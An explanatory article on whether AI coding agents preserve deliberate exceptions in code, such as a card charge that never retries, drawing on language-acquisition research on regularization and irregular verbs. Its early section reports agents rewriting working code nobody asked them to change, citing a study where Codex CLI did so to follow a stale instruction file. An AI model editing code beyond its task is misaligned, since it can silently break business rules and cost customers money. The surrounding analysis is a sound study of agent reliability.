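# Coding agents and deliberate exceptions to a codebase's dominant pattern

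## What a deliberate exception is and how an agent can erase it

Programs tend to do the same job the same way throughout. A deliberate exception is code whose authors departed from the surrounding pattern for a reason. Coding agents are language models that read files, edit them and run commands to complete a programming task. They now write a good deal of the code around such exceptions, and it isn't obvious whether they preserve them.

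Take an invented example. An online shop's program calls twelve outside services. Eleven of the calls retry three times on failure. The call that charges the customer's card never retries, because a retry could charge the customer twice. Four of the twelve lines might look like this:

```
tax.rate(order, retries=3)
stock.check(order, retries=3)
shipping.quote(order, retries=3)
payments.charge(order, retries=0)
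```

Leach's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency*, an engineering article from the payment company Stripe, lists three ways a call between two computers can fail. The connection may never open, the call may break off halfway, or the call may succeed but the reply get lost. In the last case, the shop sees an error although the customer has already paid. Retrying would then charge the customer again, whereas repeating a tax-rate lookup does no harm. Leach's remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that the shop attaches to the charge so that the payment company can recognise a repeat and send back the stored result. The shop in the example doesn't use one. Even with keys, Adyen, another payment company, tells its customers not to retry a failed request unless the response carries a header marking the error as transient.

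So the reason for `retries=0` lies in how a payment company handles repeated requests, and nothing in the line itself records it.

### How existing code and instructions reach the model

A language model by itself takes in text and puts out text. It cannot edit a file, run a test or remember yesterday's session, as *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) points out. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, supplies those abilities. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI are harnesses.

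*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how one coding agent works. Suppose a developer asks for a call to a new loyalty-points service. The harness assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools, any written guidance it has found, a note on the working directory and, at the end, the developer's request. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, such as a command to print a file. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop continues until the model returns a final message.

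An agent therefore sees existing code only after a command opens the file and the harness adds its text to the prompt. An agent that reads three of the eleven ordinary calls but never opens the payment file won't see the exception. The agent can also lose text it has already seen. Every model has a context window, a limit on how much it can take in at once, and when a session nears that limit the harness replaces the conversation with a summary. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed instructions from early in a conversation may be lost when this happens. If a developer types "never retry payments" early in a long session, the instruction may be gone by the time the agent gets to the payment file.

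That is one reason projects keep an instruction file, which contains project guidance that the harness gives the agent at the start of a session. Claude Code uses CLAUDE.md. Many other tools use AGENTS.md, a shared format that more than 60,000 open-source projects use, according to its website. The sample file on that site lists setup commands, test commands and style rules such as single quotes. Claude Code can also read AGENTS.md when a project has no CLAUDE.md.

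An instruction file is still only more text in the prompt. Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md as "context, not enforced configuration" and warns that if two instructions contradict each other, the model may pick one arbitrarily. Claude Code also strips standalone HTML comments from CLAUDE.md before the model sees it, so if a team explained its payment rule in such a comment, only human readers would see the explanation. For AGENTS.md, the published rule on conflicts is that the file closest to the edited code takes precedence and the user's chat messages override everything. This rule doesn't cover conflicts between instructions and existing code.

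The harness determines what the model reads, so a result about an agent is about the model and harness together. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) points out that a harness update can change an agent's behaviour without any change to the model.

### Overwritten exceptions and missed exceptions

An agent can overwrite the payment rule. For example, a developer asks for better logging on all service calls, and the agent also changes `retries=0` to `retries=3`. Agents sometimes rewrite working code that nobody asked them to touch. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) recorded Codex CLI doing so to satisfy an out-of-date AGENTS.md.

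The agent can also fail to apply the exception to new code. The developer asks for automatic subscription renewals, which also charge cards. The agent looks at how the program calls other services, finds retries nearly everywhere, and writes `retries=3`. The original payment line is unchanged, but renewals can now bill people twice.

An overwritten exception is easier to catch than a missed one. It shows up in the list of changes as a deleted line, which a reviewer may notice, and a test that counts charges after a failed request would fail. When an agent misses an exception, it deletes nothing, the new line looks like its neighbours, and the old test covers only the old call. *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) describes this kind of patch in general terms, as one that follows the request, matches local style and passes the tests but breaks a business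 rule that nobody had written into the repository (the project's store of code and history).

It also matters when interpreting the research. An experiment in which agents add a new function is evidence about missed exceptions, but it provides little evidence about whether the same agents would leave an existing exception alone while editing the code around it.

### Default choice, precedent and instruction

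An agent might return the renewal code with three retries for more than one reason. *Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) separates three influences on what an agent writes, and any of them could cause either failure.

One is the agent's default choice, which is what it writes when the repository holds no relevant example and no instruction applies. Zhu and colleagues measured defaults by deleting every comparable piece of code from a small program, giving the agent the same task many times, and counting as the default whatever it chose in more than half of the sessions. The equivalent here would be to delete all twelve calls and ask for a function that charges a card. If the agent still adds retries, the eleven neighbouring calls aren't the cause. The result is hard to predict. Leach gives the standard advice to retry calls to remote services, but the same article uses the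 double charge as its example of what can go wrong. A model that has learned both might well leave retries out of a payment call without being told to, in which case the default would protect the exception.

Another is precedent, meaning existing code that shows how developers did a comparable job before. The eleven ordinary calls and the payment call are all precedents for the renewal code, but a person who knew the business would say that only the payment call applies. What the agent writes depends on which code it treats as comparable, and the number of examples alone doesn't determine that. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, where an example appeared could matter more than how many there were.

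The remaining influence is a written instruction. Suppose someone adds "all service calls retry three times" to AGENTS.md with the tax and shipping services in mind. An agent that then adds retries to the renewal call, or to the original payment call, is following that instruction. This is not a pull toward the majority, since the agent would do the same if most calls had no retries. Instructions can also protect an exception. A priority rule specifies a choice and gives it precedence over existing code, for example "calls that move money never retry, whatever the other calls do".

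In the shop example, the eleven calls and the careless instruction both push the agent in the same direction, and its default may too, so you can't tell from the finished code which of them caused the result. The only way to find out is to keep the task fixed and change one influence at a time. This is worth doing because each cause needs a different fix. A bad instruction needs rewriting, while a misleading precedent needs a better example nearby or a rule that overrides it. Moving examples around does nothing about a default the agent had before it opened a file.

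### Why an exception can look exactly like a mistake

If a developer had forgotten to add retries to the payment call, the line would be identical. Zhu and colleagues observe that existing code shows what earlier developers chose but rarely why.

Software engineers have built tools on the assumption that the odd one out is wrong. Engler, Chen and colleagues, in *Bugs as Deviant Behavior*, looked for errors in the Linux and OpenBSD operating systems without knowing the rules those systems were supposed to obey. Their programs inferred the rules from common practice. If a call to one function comes with a call to another 999 times out of 1,000, the pairing is probably a rule and the single departure probably an error. To decide which departures to inspect first, they scored each candidate rule with

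z = (e/n − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where n is the number of cases, e the number that follow the rule, and p₀ an expected rate of compliance, typically 0.9. A high score makes the departures look more like errors.

For the shop, with 11 of 12 calls retrying, z is about 0.2, which is almost no evidence. If the program grows until 119 of 120 calls retry, z rises to about 3.3, and at 999 of 1,000 it passes 10. The payment rule is just as sound in the large program as in the small one, and looks worse only because there are more ordinary calls around it.

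The method found hundreds of real errors, many of which the Linux developers fixed, so conforming to the majority is often the right guess. Engler and colleagues acknowledged that, because they were not developers of either system, they could mistake correct code for an error when the reason it was correct was not obvious. *A Systematic Evaluation of Static API-Misuse Detectors* (2017) measured this problem in tools that learn the usual way of calling a software library and flag departures from it. Among the false alarms in the tools' top twenty findings, 34.3% came from uncommon but valid code, which the tools could not distinguish from invalid code.

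Researchers who study copied code face the same ambiguity. *Do Code Clones Matter?* (2017) notes that a developer may sensibly make one copy differ from the others to meet different requirements, and that researchers need to establish whether the developer knew about the other copies. In three Java systems, *On the Relationship of Inconsistent Software Clones and Faults* (2016) found faults in 17% of the copies that differed from their counterparts. The chance that a given difference is a mistake could be higher or lower, since a copy's fault may be unrelated to the difference and a harmless difference may still be an accident.

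None of this establishes how likely `retries=0` is to be a mistake. An agent that sees the line without a comment has reasonable statistical grounds for changing it to match the other calls, but an agent that sees a comment about double charges above it does not. That comment can also become outdated. If the shop starts sending idempotency keys and its provider permits the retry, the exception is no longer needed, and making the call match the others is an improvement. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) found the opposite error, in which agents copied unsafe existing code into new code when they should have departed from it.

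### Regularization, and why language research is relevant

Linguists have a word for smoothing out variation. Regularization means producing less variation than the input contained, usually by overusing the commonest form. The usual contrast is with probability matching, which means producing each form about as often as it occurred in the input. (Researchers often measure the difference with entropy, which is zero when a speaker uses only one form.)

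In the shop, 11 of 12 calls retry, or about 92%. Say an agent goes on to write 120 more calls, of which 10 charge a card. An agent that matched probabilities would give retries to about 110 of them and leave about 10 without. One that regularized completely would give retries to all 120, and one that regularized partly might leave three or four without. But counting forms doesn't show whether they landed in the right places:

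| How the agent chooses | Calls with retries | Calls without | Card charges wrongly retried | Other calls wrongly left without retries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability matching, at random | about 110 | about 10 | about 9 of 10 | about 9 of 110 |
| Complete regularization | 120 | 0 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 110 |
| By whether the call charges a card | 110 | 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 110 |

The probability matcher reproduces the original proportions, but it still endangers nine payments in ten and makes more errors in total than the regularizer. The shop needs the behavior in the bottom row, which linguists call conditioned variation, meaning variation that can be predicted from context. *Atypical birdsong and artificial languages* gives the example of the English plural ending, which has one sound in "cats", another in "dogs" and a third in "horses", depending on how the noun ends.

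Language research is useful here because researchers have spent decades measuring how learners handle forms that break a pattern, often in experiments that control the exact proportions. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* describes work in which children tended to regularize unpredictable variation, while adults were more likely to reproduce it. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* reviews evidence that learners of all ages cope better when the variation is conditioned, meaning that context predicts which form appears. For the shop's developers, the payment rule is fully conditioned. A newcomer who sees one uncommented example may take it for noise, a rule about the checkout page, or a rule about that one provider, and only some of those readings would carry over to renewals.

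The comparison fits a missed exception better than an erased one. A child who says "goed" produces a new regular form but doesn't go back and change "went" in other people's sentences. A coding agent with permission to edit files can change exceptions that other people have already written.

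## Laboratory studies of people learning inconsistent languages

Nobody knows exactly which sentences a child learning English has heard. To study how learners treat irregular input, psychologists therefore invent a small language, decide how often each form appears in it, and teach it to volunteers over several days. They then ask the volunteers to describe new scenes. If the volunteers use a form more or less often than it appeared in the lessons, the change came from the learners.

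In *Regularizing Unpredictable Variation*, Hudson Kam and Newport (2005) used this method to test whether adults would make inconsistent input more regular, as a deaf boy had done. The boy, whom researchers call Simon, learned American Sign Language only from his parents, who had learned it in their late teens and used many of its required forms inconsistently. Simon's signing was much more regular than theirs.

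### Unpredictable words

Their language for adults had 51 words, including 36 nouns and two determiners (small words like "the" or "a"). Forty adults watched videotaped scenes with spoken descriptions, in six sessions of just under half an hour each. The language was regular except that the determiner was sometimes missing. Nouns had one 45%, 60%, 75% or 100% of the time, depending on the group, and nothing in the sentence predicted when. In the test, each person saw a new scene, heard the verb and finished the sentence.

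On average, the adults used determiners about as often as they had heard them, and most individuals varied their use just as the lessons had. Of the eight adults who heard determiners 60% of the time and took this test, two never used them and none used them every time.

Fifteen children, aged about six on average, learned a smaller version of the language with 12 nouns and one determiner, as an experimenter acted it out with toys. Their average use of determiners was close to the adults', but the average did not reflect how individual children used them. Of the seven who heard the determiner 60% of the time, five followed a fixed pattern, and four of those five never used it.

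So most of these children regularized toward the form that was less common in the sentences they heard, probably because the experimenter had also drilled the nouns as vocabulary, without determiners. If you count those drills, only 35% of the nouns the children heard had a determiner. Which form is dominant depends on what you count. The same problem comes up with code, since an agent may read examples in tests and documentation as well as in the program itself.

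The samples were small, and the eight adults who took the children's version did not differ significantly from the children. Hudson Kam and Newport found a significant difference only when they compared the children with the adults from the larger experiment.

Hudson Kam and Newport (2009), in *Getting it right by getting it wrong*, then varied the number of alternatives to the main determiner. Sixty adults heard the main determiner with 60% of nouns. For one group, the other 40% had no determiner. For the other groups, 2, 4, 8 or 16 alternatives were spread randomly across that 40%, so each of the 16 appeared with only 2.5% of nouns. Adults who heard two alternatives used the main determiner only slightly more often than they had heard it, while those who heard 16 used it almost 90% of the time. The latter had noticed the alternatives, because they rated sentences containing them well above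 sentences of a kind they had never heard.

In the same paper, children settled on a fixed pattern with far fewer rival forms than adults needed. After inconsistent lessons with at most four rivals to the main determiner, 19 of 22 children used a fixed pattern, compared with only 2 of 12 adults. But the children did not reliably choose the most common form. Eight always used the main determiner, another eight never used any determiner, one always used a rival, and two invented rules of their own, such as using determiners with objects but never with subjects.

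The two papers report identical results for children who heard no rival forms, down to the number in each category, so these may be the same children. Later work supports the finding. *Learning a Language from Inconsistent Input* (Austin, Schuler and colleagues, 2022) again describes children producing inconsistent forms more consistently than they heard them. But Chen and Schuler (2022) point out that children do not always regularize probabilistic variation.

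### Rare words that follow a rule

Adults who heard 16 competing determiners might have regularized simply because each one was rare. To test this, Hudson Kam and Newport kept the frequencies almost exactly the same and changed only which nouns the rare determiners appeared with. Each rare determiner now appeared with a single noun, every time that noun was used, and the two common determiners covered the other 20 nouns.

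A new group of eleven adults learned this version and mostly got it right, choosing a wrong determiner or leaving it out in about 16% of their noun phrases. By a comparable measure, people who learned the unpredictable version departed from what they had heard in 44% of their noun phrases. When the new group made mistakes, they didn't favor the common determiners, so rarity alone hadn't caused the regularization.

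Of these experiments, this one comes closest to measuring whether an existing exception survives, because it tested people on nouns whose exceptional determiners they had already heard. It can't show whether they would extend an exception to a new case, since they couldn't work out from a new noun which determiner it takes. The payment rule in the shop example, by contrast, applies to any call that charges a card, including calls nobody has written yet.

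*When regularization gets it wrong* (2018) tested such a condition. Adults and six-year-olds learned two classifiers, which are words that accompany a noun and often depend on what kind of thing it names. The noun's meaning predicted which classifier it took, though not perfectly. The adults applied this criterion accurately to both familiar and new items. The children didn't pick up on it and regularized instead.

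### The tolerance threshold

The linguist Charles Yang has proposed the Tolerance Principle, which gives an exact limit on how many exceptions a pattern can have before learners stop extending it to new words. The limit is based on how long it takes to find a word in memory.

Yang supposes that a speaker searches a list one word at a time, starting with the commonest. Without a rule, the list contains all N words in the category. With a rule, it contains only the e exceptions, but the speaker must go through all of them before applying the rule to a regular word. Yang also assumes that the second commonest word occurs half as often as the commonest, the third a third as often, and so on. An average search without a rule then takes N/H(N) steps, where H(N) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N. With a rule it takes

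(e/N) × e/H(e) + (1 − e/N) × e

steps. The left-hand part is the time spent on exceptions and the right-hand part is the time spent on regular words.

For nine nouns, a search without a rule takes about 3.18 steps. A rule with four exceptions takes 3.08, which is slightly faster, and a rule with five takes 3.44, which is slower. Yang replaces the sums with natural logarithms and simplifies the comparison to

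e ≤ N / ln N

Since ln 9 is about 2.197, the threshold for nine nouns is 9/2.197, or about 4.1. A learner should form a rule if there are four exceptions but not if there are five. The tolerable share of exceptions falls as the category grows, from about 46% of nine words to 22% of 100 and 14% of 1,000.

In *Testing the Tolerance Principle*, Schuler, Yang and Newport tested 15 children, aged seven and a half on average, on a language with nine invented nouns. In one version, five nouns formed their plural with "ka" and four were exceptions. In the other, three took "ka" and six were exceptions. Each noun, including the exceptions, kept the same plural throughout. The children then heard six new nouns in the singular and had to give the plurals.

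Children who had learned four exceptions used "ka" on 91.7% of these trials, and six of the seven used it every time. With six exceptions the figure was 16.9%, and only one child in eight used "ka" throughout. This wasn't because "ka" had become rare. The regular nouns were the commonest ones in both versions, so "ka" still appeared in 58% of the plural sentences when there were six exceptions, compared with 75% when there were four. Twenty adults behaved differently. They used "ka" 65.0% and 51.7% of the time, roughly as often as they had heard it. (Researchers have since repeated the design with language models.)

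The children's result fits the threshold, but it also fits a much simpler rule of extending whatever most nouns did, since five nouns out of nine is a majority and three is not. A language with 100 nouns and 30 exceptions would distinguish the two explanations, because the regular nouns would be a large majority but the exceptions would exceed the threshold of about 22.

Ma, Chodorow and Valian (2022), in *Intolerant Data*, object to how Yang derived the threshold. Solving his comparison without the final shortcuts gives a somewhat higher threshold, for example 152.8 instead of 144.8 for 1,000 words. A more serious problem is that the formula assumes the exceptions follow the same frequency pattern as the whole list, and in a real vocabulary they may not. Ma and colleagues took ten words with seven exceptions, too many for a rule under Yang's threshold, and recalculated the search times from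 the individual word frequencies. A rule was faster when the three regular words ranked second, fifth and sixth in frequency, but slower when they ranked last. The recalculation can also go badly wrong, because a rule comes out faster even with 997 exceptions in 1,000 words if the three regular words are the most common.

Ma and colleagues also checked recordings of eight children learning English. A child who says a form like "holded" has evidently formed the "-ed" rule, so the number of irregular verbs in that child's speech up to then should be below the threshold. This was true of only one of the eight children. They don't consider this decisive, because recordings capture only a fraction of what a child says and a child may have formed the rule earlier.

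Another critic, Hans-Olav Enger, argued that the number of words following a pattern isn't the only thing that makes speakers extend it. Yang (2023) replied that the principle never implied it was.

Even if the threshold is right, it is little help in predicting whether exceptions disappear, because in Yang's account a speaker with a rule still stores every exception and checks them first. The threshold predicts how speakers treat new words, so for code it is relevant to missed exceptions rather than overwritten ones. For 12 calls the threshold is about 4.8 exceptions, far more than the shop's one, so a learner who followed the principle would extend retries to a new call unless something marked that call as different.

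### Measuring lost variation

Counting how often learners use the main form can mislead, as the children who dropped their determiners show. A measure of the variation itself avoids the problem. Ferdinand, Kirby and Smith (2017), in *The cognitive roots of regularization in language*, use Shannon entropy, which measures in bits how hard it is to predict which form comes next:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is each form's share, and the sum is over all forms. Two equally common forms give 1 bit, and a single form gives 0 bits.

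Their worked example has four determiners with shares of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, which gives an entropy of 1.97 bits. If a learner uses them with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy falls to 1.36 bits, so the learner has removed 0.61 bits, or 31% of the variation.

Variation can also become predictable without any form getting rarer. Suppose 60% of nouns belong to one class and 40% to another, and at first the determiner doesn't depend on the class. A learner then starts using the two more common determiners only with the larger class and the other two only with the smaller. The overall shares are unchanged, so the entropy is still 1.97 bits. But each class now has only two equally likely determiners, so the conditional entropy, which is the entropy when the noun's class is known, is 1 bit. It has fallen by 0.97 bits because the variation has become conditioned on the noun's class.

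In the shop, where 11 calls retry and one doesn't, the entropy is about 0.41 bits. The conditional entropy, given whether a call charges a card, is zero. If an agent changes the payment call to match the others, the conditional entropy stays at zero because every call now retries. The damage shows up in the overall entropy, which falls from 0.41 bits to zero. An experiment on agents would therefore have to report both figures and also check the payment call itself.

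### Memory load and language

Hudson Kam and Newport suggested that people regularize when they have too much to keep track of, but their experiments could not rule out that people treat language differently from other things. Reali and Griffiths (2009) found that people reduced variation when learning words and increased it when learning about coin flips, but their participants learned names for six objects and watched only one coin.

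Ferdinand and colleagues separated the two influences in an online experiment with 512 adults. Some watched marbles of two colors being drawn from a container, then showed what further draws would probably look like. Others saw an object named with two nonsense words, such as "buv" and "kal", then named it themselves. In both groups, some people saw only one container or object, while others saw six, with the examples mixed together. Each container or object had ten examples, in ratios from 5:5 to 10:0, with about 0.67 bits of variation on average.

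| What people learned | Variation one learner removed | Variation left after one learner | Variation left after many simulated learners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marbles, one container | 0.01 bits | 0.66 bits | 0.61 bits |
| Marbles, six containers | 0.17 bits | 0.50 bits | 0.43 bits |
| Words, one object | 0.19 bits | 0.48 bits | 0.16 bits |
| Words, six objects | 0.36 bits | 0.32 bits | 0.24 bits |

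With one container of marbles, people matched the probabilities they had seen. Raising the load from one item to six removed about as much variation as switching from marbles to words, and the two effects were additive, so neither depended on the other. The six-item tasks took about three times as long, so tired or inattentive participants may account for part of the load effect.

Most of the regularization happened when people produced the forms themselves. When Ferdinand and colleagues asked them afterwards to estimate the ratios with a slider, the estimates were no more regular than what they had seen, so people hadn't simply misremembered the proportions. This agrees with an experiment by Perfors, cited by Ferdinand and colleagues, in which seven ways of making a language harder to take in had no effect on regularization.

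People sometimes regularized toward the less common form. Of the 570 sets of responses that were more regular than the examples, 150 overused that form. This was more likely when it had appeared early, though the effect was small. Because people regularized in both directions, the average share of the more common form hardly changed, and a researcher who measured only that average would have concluded that people were matching probabilities.

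### Chains of learners

The last column of the table comes from a simulation in which each learner's output becomes the next learner's lesson. People learning about marbles in six containers and people learning one object's names removed similar amounts of variation, 0.17 and 0.19 bits. After many simulated generations, however, 0.43 bits of variation remain for the marbles and 0.16 for the names. The names end up less varied because people who had heard only one word for the object hardly ever used another, so a simulated chain that gets down to one word tends to stay there.

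Reali and Griffiths had studied such chains with a Bayesian model. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, meaning a set of expectations about what is likely, and adjusts it to fit the evidence. For two competing words, let p be the share of the time that speakers use one of them. A convenient prior gives each value of p a weight proportional to

[p(1 − p)]^(a − 1)

If a is 1, the learner considers every share equally likely. If a is below 1, the learner expects one word to dominate but does not know which. After hearing one of the words x times out of n, the learner expects it next with probability (x + a)/(n + 2a).

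Two learners, one unbiased (a = 1) and one biased (a = 0.1), hear each of two words five times. Each learner picks a value of p with probability proportional to how plausible it now seems, then produces ten words at that rate. The unbiased learner has a 1.7% chance of using only one word all ten times and the biased learner has a 2.1% chance, so telling them apart would take thousands of participants. If another learner of the same type then learns from each one's output, and so on down a chain, in the long run 18% of generations in the unbiased chain use a single word, compared with 77% in the biased chain. Each generation provides limited evidence, so the prior affects the result a little each time, and eventually the chain reflects only the prior and the original 5:5 split has no effect.

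When Reali and Griffiths had people pass a language along in chains, inconsistent names for objects became regular, which revealed a bias that was hard to see in individual learners. But Ferdinand and colleagues note other work in which passing a language along weakened learners' biases or canceled them out.

Smith and Wonnacott (2010) found that variation can also survive in a chain of learners. Adults learned a language with two plural markers that varied unpredictably. Those learning on their own largely preserved the unpredictability, but it declined along the chains. Both markers often survived because learners came to use one with some nouns and the other with the rest. Conditional entropy therefore fell, while overall entropy could stay high.

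A repository that agents edit month after month is something like a chain of learners, since each session may read code that an earlier session wrote. But every learner in a chain produces the whole language afresh, whereas the old payment line in a repository stays as it is until somebody changes it. A weak bias could therefore build up quickly in new calls while the original exception remains unchanged.

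### Two predictions for coding agents

The human results suggest that load increases regularization. If this carries over to agents, they should overuse the dominant pattern more when a task involves more exceptions at once. An experimenter could test this in the shop by keeping the retry code fixed and varying the number of unrelated exceptions the agent must respect in the same task, say none, five or fifteen. If load matters, the agent should write card charges with retries more often as that number rises. The experimenter would need to check the session log to confirm that the agent opened the payment file in every run.

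This prediction is doubtful because people in these experiments had to produce forms from memory, and most of the regularization seems to happen during recall. An agent can have the payment line in its prompt while it writes, or reopen the file if it doesn't. A long prompt may cause other problems, but we can't learn that from the human data.

The other prediction is that an exception is easier to keep when something visible determines where it applies. The experiment could closely follow Hudson Kam and Newport's design. It would use two versions of a repository with the same number of calls that don't retry. In the first, these would be exactly the calls that charge cards, while in the second they would be scattered at random. The agent would edit existing calls in some sessions and add new ones in others. If it resembles the adult learners, it should preserve the exceptions and extend them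 correctly in the first repository, and fall back on retries more often in the second. If it does equally badly in both, it is responding to the counts and ignoring whether a call charges a card, much as the six-year-olds ignored the condition for using the classifiers.

Neither version includes a comment, and none of the experiments described here taught learners the reason for an exception. The nearest evidence comes from another experiment by Perfors, also cited by Ferdinand and colleagues. People in it regularized more when they believed that variation in the names of objects could come from typing errors. By analogy, a comment giving the reason should help even when the condition is hard to see from the code alone.

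## Records of children's speech and of irregular verbs over centuries

People in the laboratory experiments had to remember an exception for a few days, but English speakers have kept some irregular verbs for 1,200 years. Most English verbs take "-ed" in the past tense and about 180 don't, so recordings of children and collections of old texts show which exceptions survive outside the laboratory.

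### Children who say "goed"

Psychologists call errors such as "comed" and "goed" overregularization. Gary Marcus and colleagues measured how common it is in *Overregularization in language acquisition* (1992), using 11,521 past-tense uses of irregular verbs from the everyday speech of 83 children. Their error rate was

errors / (errors + correct irregular forms)

and the median was 2.5%, or about one "goed" for every 39 correct forms.

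A child with a low average error rate might still get everything wrong for one month. Marcus, Ullman and colleagues (1990) checked for such periods in *Overregularization*, an earlier version with 69 children, and mostly didn't find them. One boy, Adam, never had an error rate above 6% in any month. Only three of the 25 children with their own transcripts had overall rates above 8%, although one of them, Abe, reached 23% overall and 50% in his worst month. The errors also continued for years alongside correct forms. Adam regularized "feel" just before he turned three and again after he turned five.

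Marcus and colleagues proposed the blocking account to explain why the errors are rare but persistent. In this account, children have a memory for irregular forms and a rule that can add "-ed" to any verb. If the child remembers "went", that memory blocks the rule. If the child doesn't recall it in time, the rule applies and the child says "goed". The account fits the finding that children made fewer errors on the irregular forms their parents used most. It also explains why adults make the same mistake with rare verbs. *Why do children say "breaked"?* gives the example of "strived" for "strove", and few readers will know that the past tense of "shend", an old verb meaning "to shame", is "shent".

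The rival account has no separate rule. In 1986 Rumelhart and McClelland built a connectionist model, a network of simple units whose connections strengthen or weaken with training, to convert the sounds of a verb into the sounds of its past tense. It first learned ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular. They then added 410 more, so that 80% of the verbs were regular, and the network began to regularize irregular verbs it had previously got right. With further training it got them right again. On this account, learning regular verbs causes the errors because it changes the same connections that the irregular verbs depend on.

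Marcus and colleagues looked for that effect in children and found none. Error rates didn't rise as the number or share of regular verbs grew in the speech of the children or their parents. Children made fewer errors on irregular verbs that sounded like other irregulars, but they didn't make more errors on those that sounded like regular verbs. The researchers concluded that a network might describe well how people remember irregular forms, but not how they produce regular ones.

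Their recordings, however, captured little of what the children said. *A Dense Corpus Study of Past Tense and Plural Overregularization in English* (Maslen, Theakston and colleagues, 2004) estimates that earlier samples covered 1–2% of a child's speech. The researchers studied only one boy, Brian, but captured 8–10% of his speech between the ages of two and just over three, and made similarly dense recordings for a week of each month until he was nearly four. His overall error rate was 7.81%, but it was 43.5% in one batch of recordings shortly before his third birthday. He kept regularizing some verbs even though he and his mother had used the correct forms hundreds of times. This is hard to reconcile with the blocking account, under which that much repetition should fix a form in memory. The researchers also found signs that his errors were related to the balance of regular and irregular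 words in his speech, as a connectionist would expect.

They also describe a reanalysis by Maratsos, in which Adam's overall error rate was 3.6% but his rate for verbs that appeared fewer than ten times in his recordings was 54%. These made up 22 of his 53 irregular verbs. Common verbs like "went" dominate an average over all uses, so the overall error rate can be low even when a child gets many of the rarer exceptions wrong. A test of coding agents could mislead in the same way if it counted lines instead of kinds of exception.

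### Which verbs stayed irregular

Erez Lieberman, Jean-Baptiste Michel and colleagues followed 177 verbs that were irregular in Old English. According to Harvard SEAS's *Harvard scientists predict the future of the past tense* (2007), 145 of them were still irregular in Middle English and 98 are today. "Help", "laugh" and "walk" are among those that changed. Rare verbs changed fastest, at a rate proportional to

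1 / √(frequency of use)

Suppose people use one verb 100 times as often as another. The square root of 100 is 10, so the rarer verb should regularize ten times as fast. If half the verbs as common as the first regularize within 2,000 years, half of those as rare as the second do so within 200. After 600 years, about 81% of the common group would still be irregular, compared with 12.5% of the rare group. The team's estimates of these half-lives ranged from 300 years for "shrive" to 38,800 for "be". They picked "wed" as the next verb likely to regularize.

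Every verb in that sample started out irregular, so the study could count verbs that became regular but not regular verbs that became irregular. Cuskley, Pugliese and colleagues (2014), in *Internal and External Dynamics in Language*, looked for both changes in American texts from 1830 to 1989. Of 3,596 verb roots that appeared in every decade, only 81 had competing forms or changed. Three switched completely to the regular form ("smelled", "spilled" and "spelled"), and three switched completely to the irregular form ("quit", "lit" and "wed"), although the forecast was that "wed" would become regular.

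The proportion of English verbs that are regular rose over those 160 years, mainly because new verbs entered the language as regulars. Most of the old irregular verbs stayed irregular, and they accounted for 65–70% of past-tense use throughout.

A repository can change in the same way. If the shop grows from 12 outside calls to 120 and the card charge is still the only one without retries, the share of calls without retries falls from 8.3% to 0.8% even though no one has overwritten an exception. Trends across many repositories, such as changes in naming styles on GitHub, should therefore be read with caution, because finding out whether exceptions are disappearing requires following individual lines.

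### Chance or preference

When one form replaces another, speakers may not have preferred the new one. People copy the forms they happen to hear, so a form can become more common by chance. Biologists call this drift and contrast it with selection, which for language means a consistent bias toward one form.

Newberry, Ahern and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting evolutionary forces in language change*, tried to separate the two for 36 verbs with competing past tenses, using American texts from 1810 to 2009. They divided each verb's history into periods and calculated the share of uses that took a given form in each. For two neighboring periods with shares v₁ and v₂ at times t₁ and t₂, their test uses the rescaled change

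Y = (v₂ − v₁) / √(2v₁(1 − v₁)(t₂ − t₁))

The denominator adjusts for chance producing bigger swings over longer intervals and when the two forms are about equally common. Over 20 years, a rise from 50% to 60% gives a Y of about 0.032, while a rise from 5% to 15% gives about 0.073. If only chance is at work, a verb's Y values should average near zero.

For six verbs, the average differed significantly from zero at the 5% level. Two were becoming regular ("weaved" and "smelled") and four irregular ("lit", "woke", "snuck" and "dove"). Newberry and colleagues suggest rhyme as one cause. "Dove" gained on "dived" in the twentieth century as cars made "drive" and "drove" more common. Exceptions that form a small pattern of their own can therefore gain new members.

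Chance was enough to explain the changes in most of the other verbs. It also affected rare verbs more strongly, which may be another reason for the pattern Lieberman's team found. Rare verbs may change faster partly because their forms fluctuate more, and verbs that start out irregular can at first only move toward regular forms.

The result for any particular verb is less reliable. In *Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora* (2018), Karjus, Kirby and colleagues repeated the analysis with 13 ways of dividing the texts into periods. Under most divisions, between three and seven verbs still showed selection, but not always the same ones. Only "light", "smell", "sneak" and "wake" showed it under most divisions, so the evidence of selection for "dove" and "weaved" depends on how the researcher divides the texts.

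This happened with "burn". Newberry's team gave each period roughly the same number of examples, so the early periods were long because fewer texts survive from then. "Burned" already made up 86% of uses in the first period, which left little change to detect. When the same texts are divided by decade, "burned" starts at 36% and climbs to 62% and then 82%, which looks much more like selection.

Guerrero Montero, Karjus and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Detection and Quantification of Selective Forces in Language Change*, used a method that works better for forms whose share of use is close to 0% or 100%. They found clear selection toward the irregular form for "catch", "light", "wake" and "quit", and toward the regular form for six verbs, including "burn" and "smell". For most of the 36 verbs, they still had difficulty ruling out chance. All three analyses support selection toward "lit",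 "woke" and "smelled", and of these, "lit" and "woke" are exceptions that became more common.

### Frequency and purpose in code

"Frequency" has no obvious meaning for the shop's payment line. The line may run a million times a day, but it appears in the code once, and running it doesn't show it to an agent. Frequent use protects "went" because speakers have to remember it. An agent can reread the exception, so the closest equivalent to a child failing to remember "went" is an agent failing to open the payment file. Whether the agent opens that file probably matters more than how often the exception occurs.

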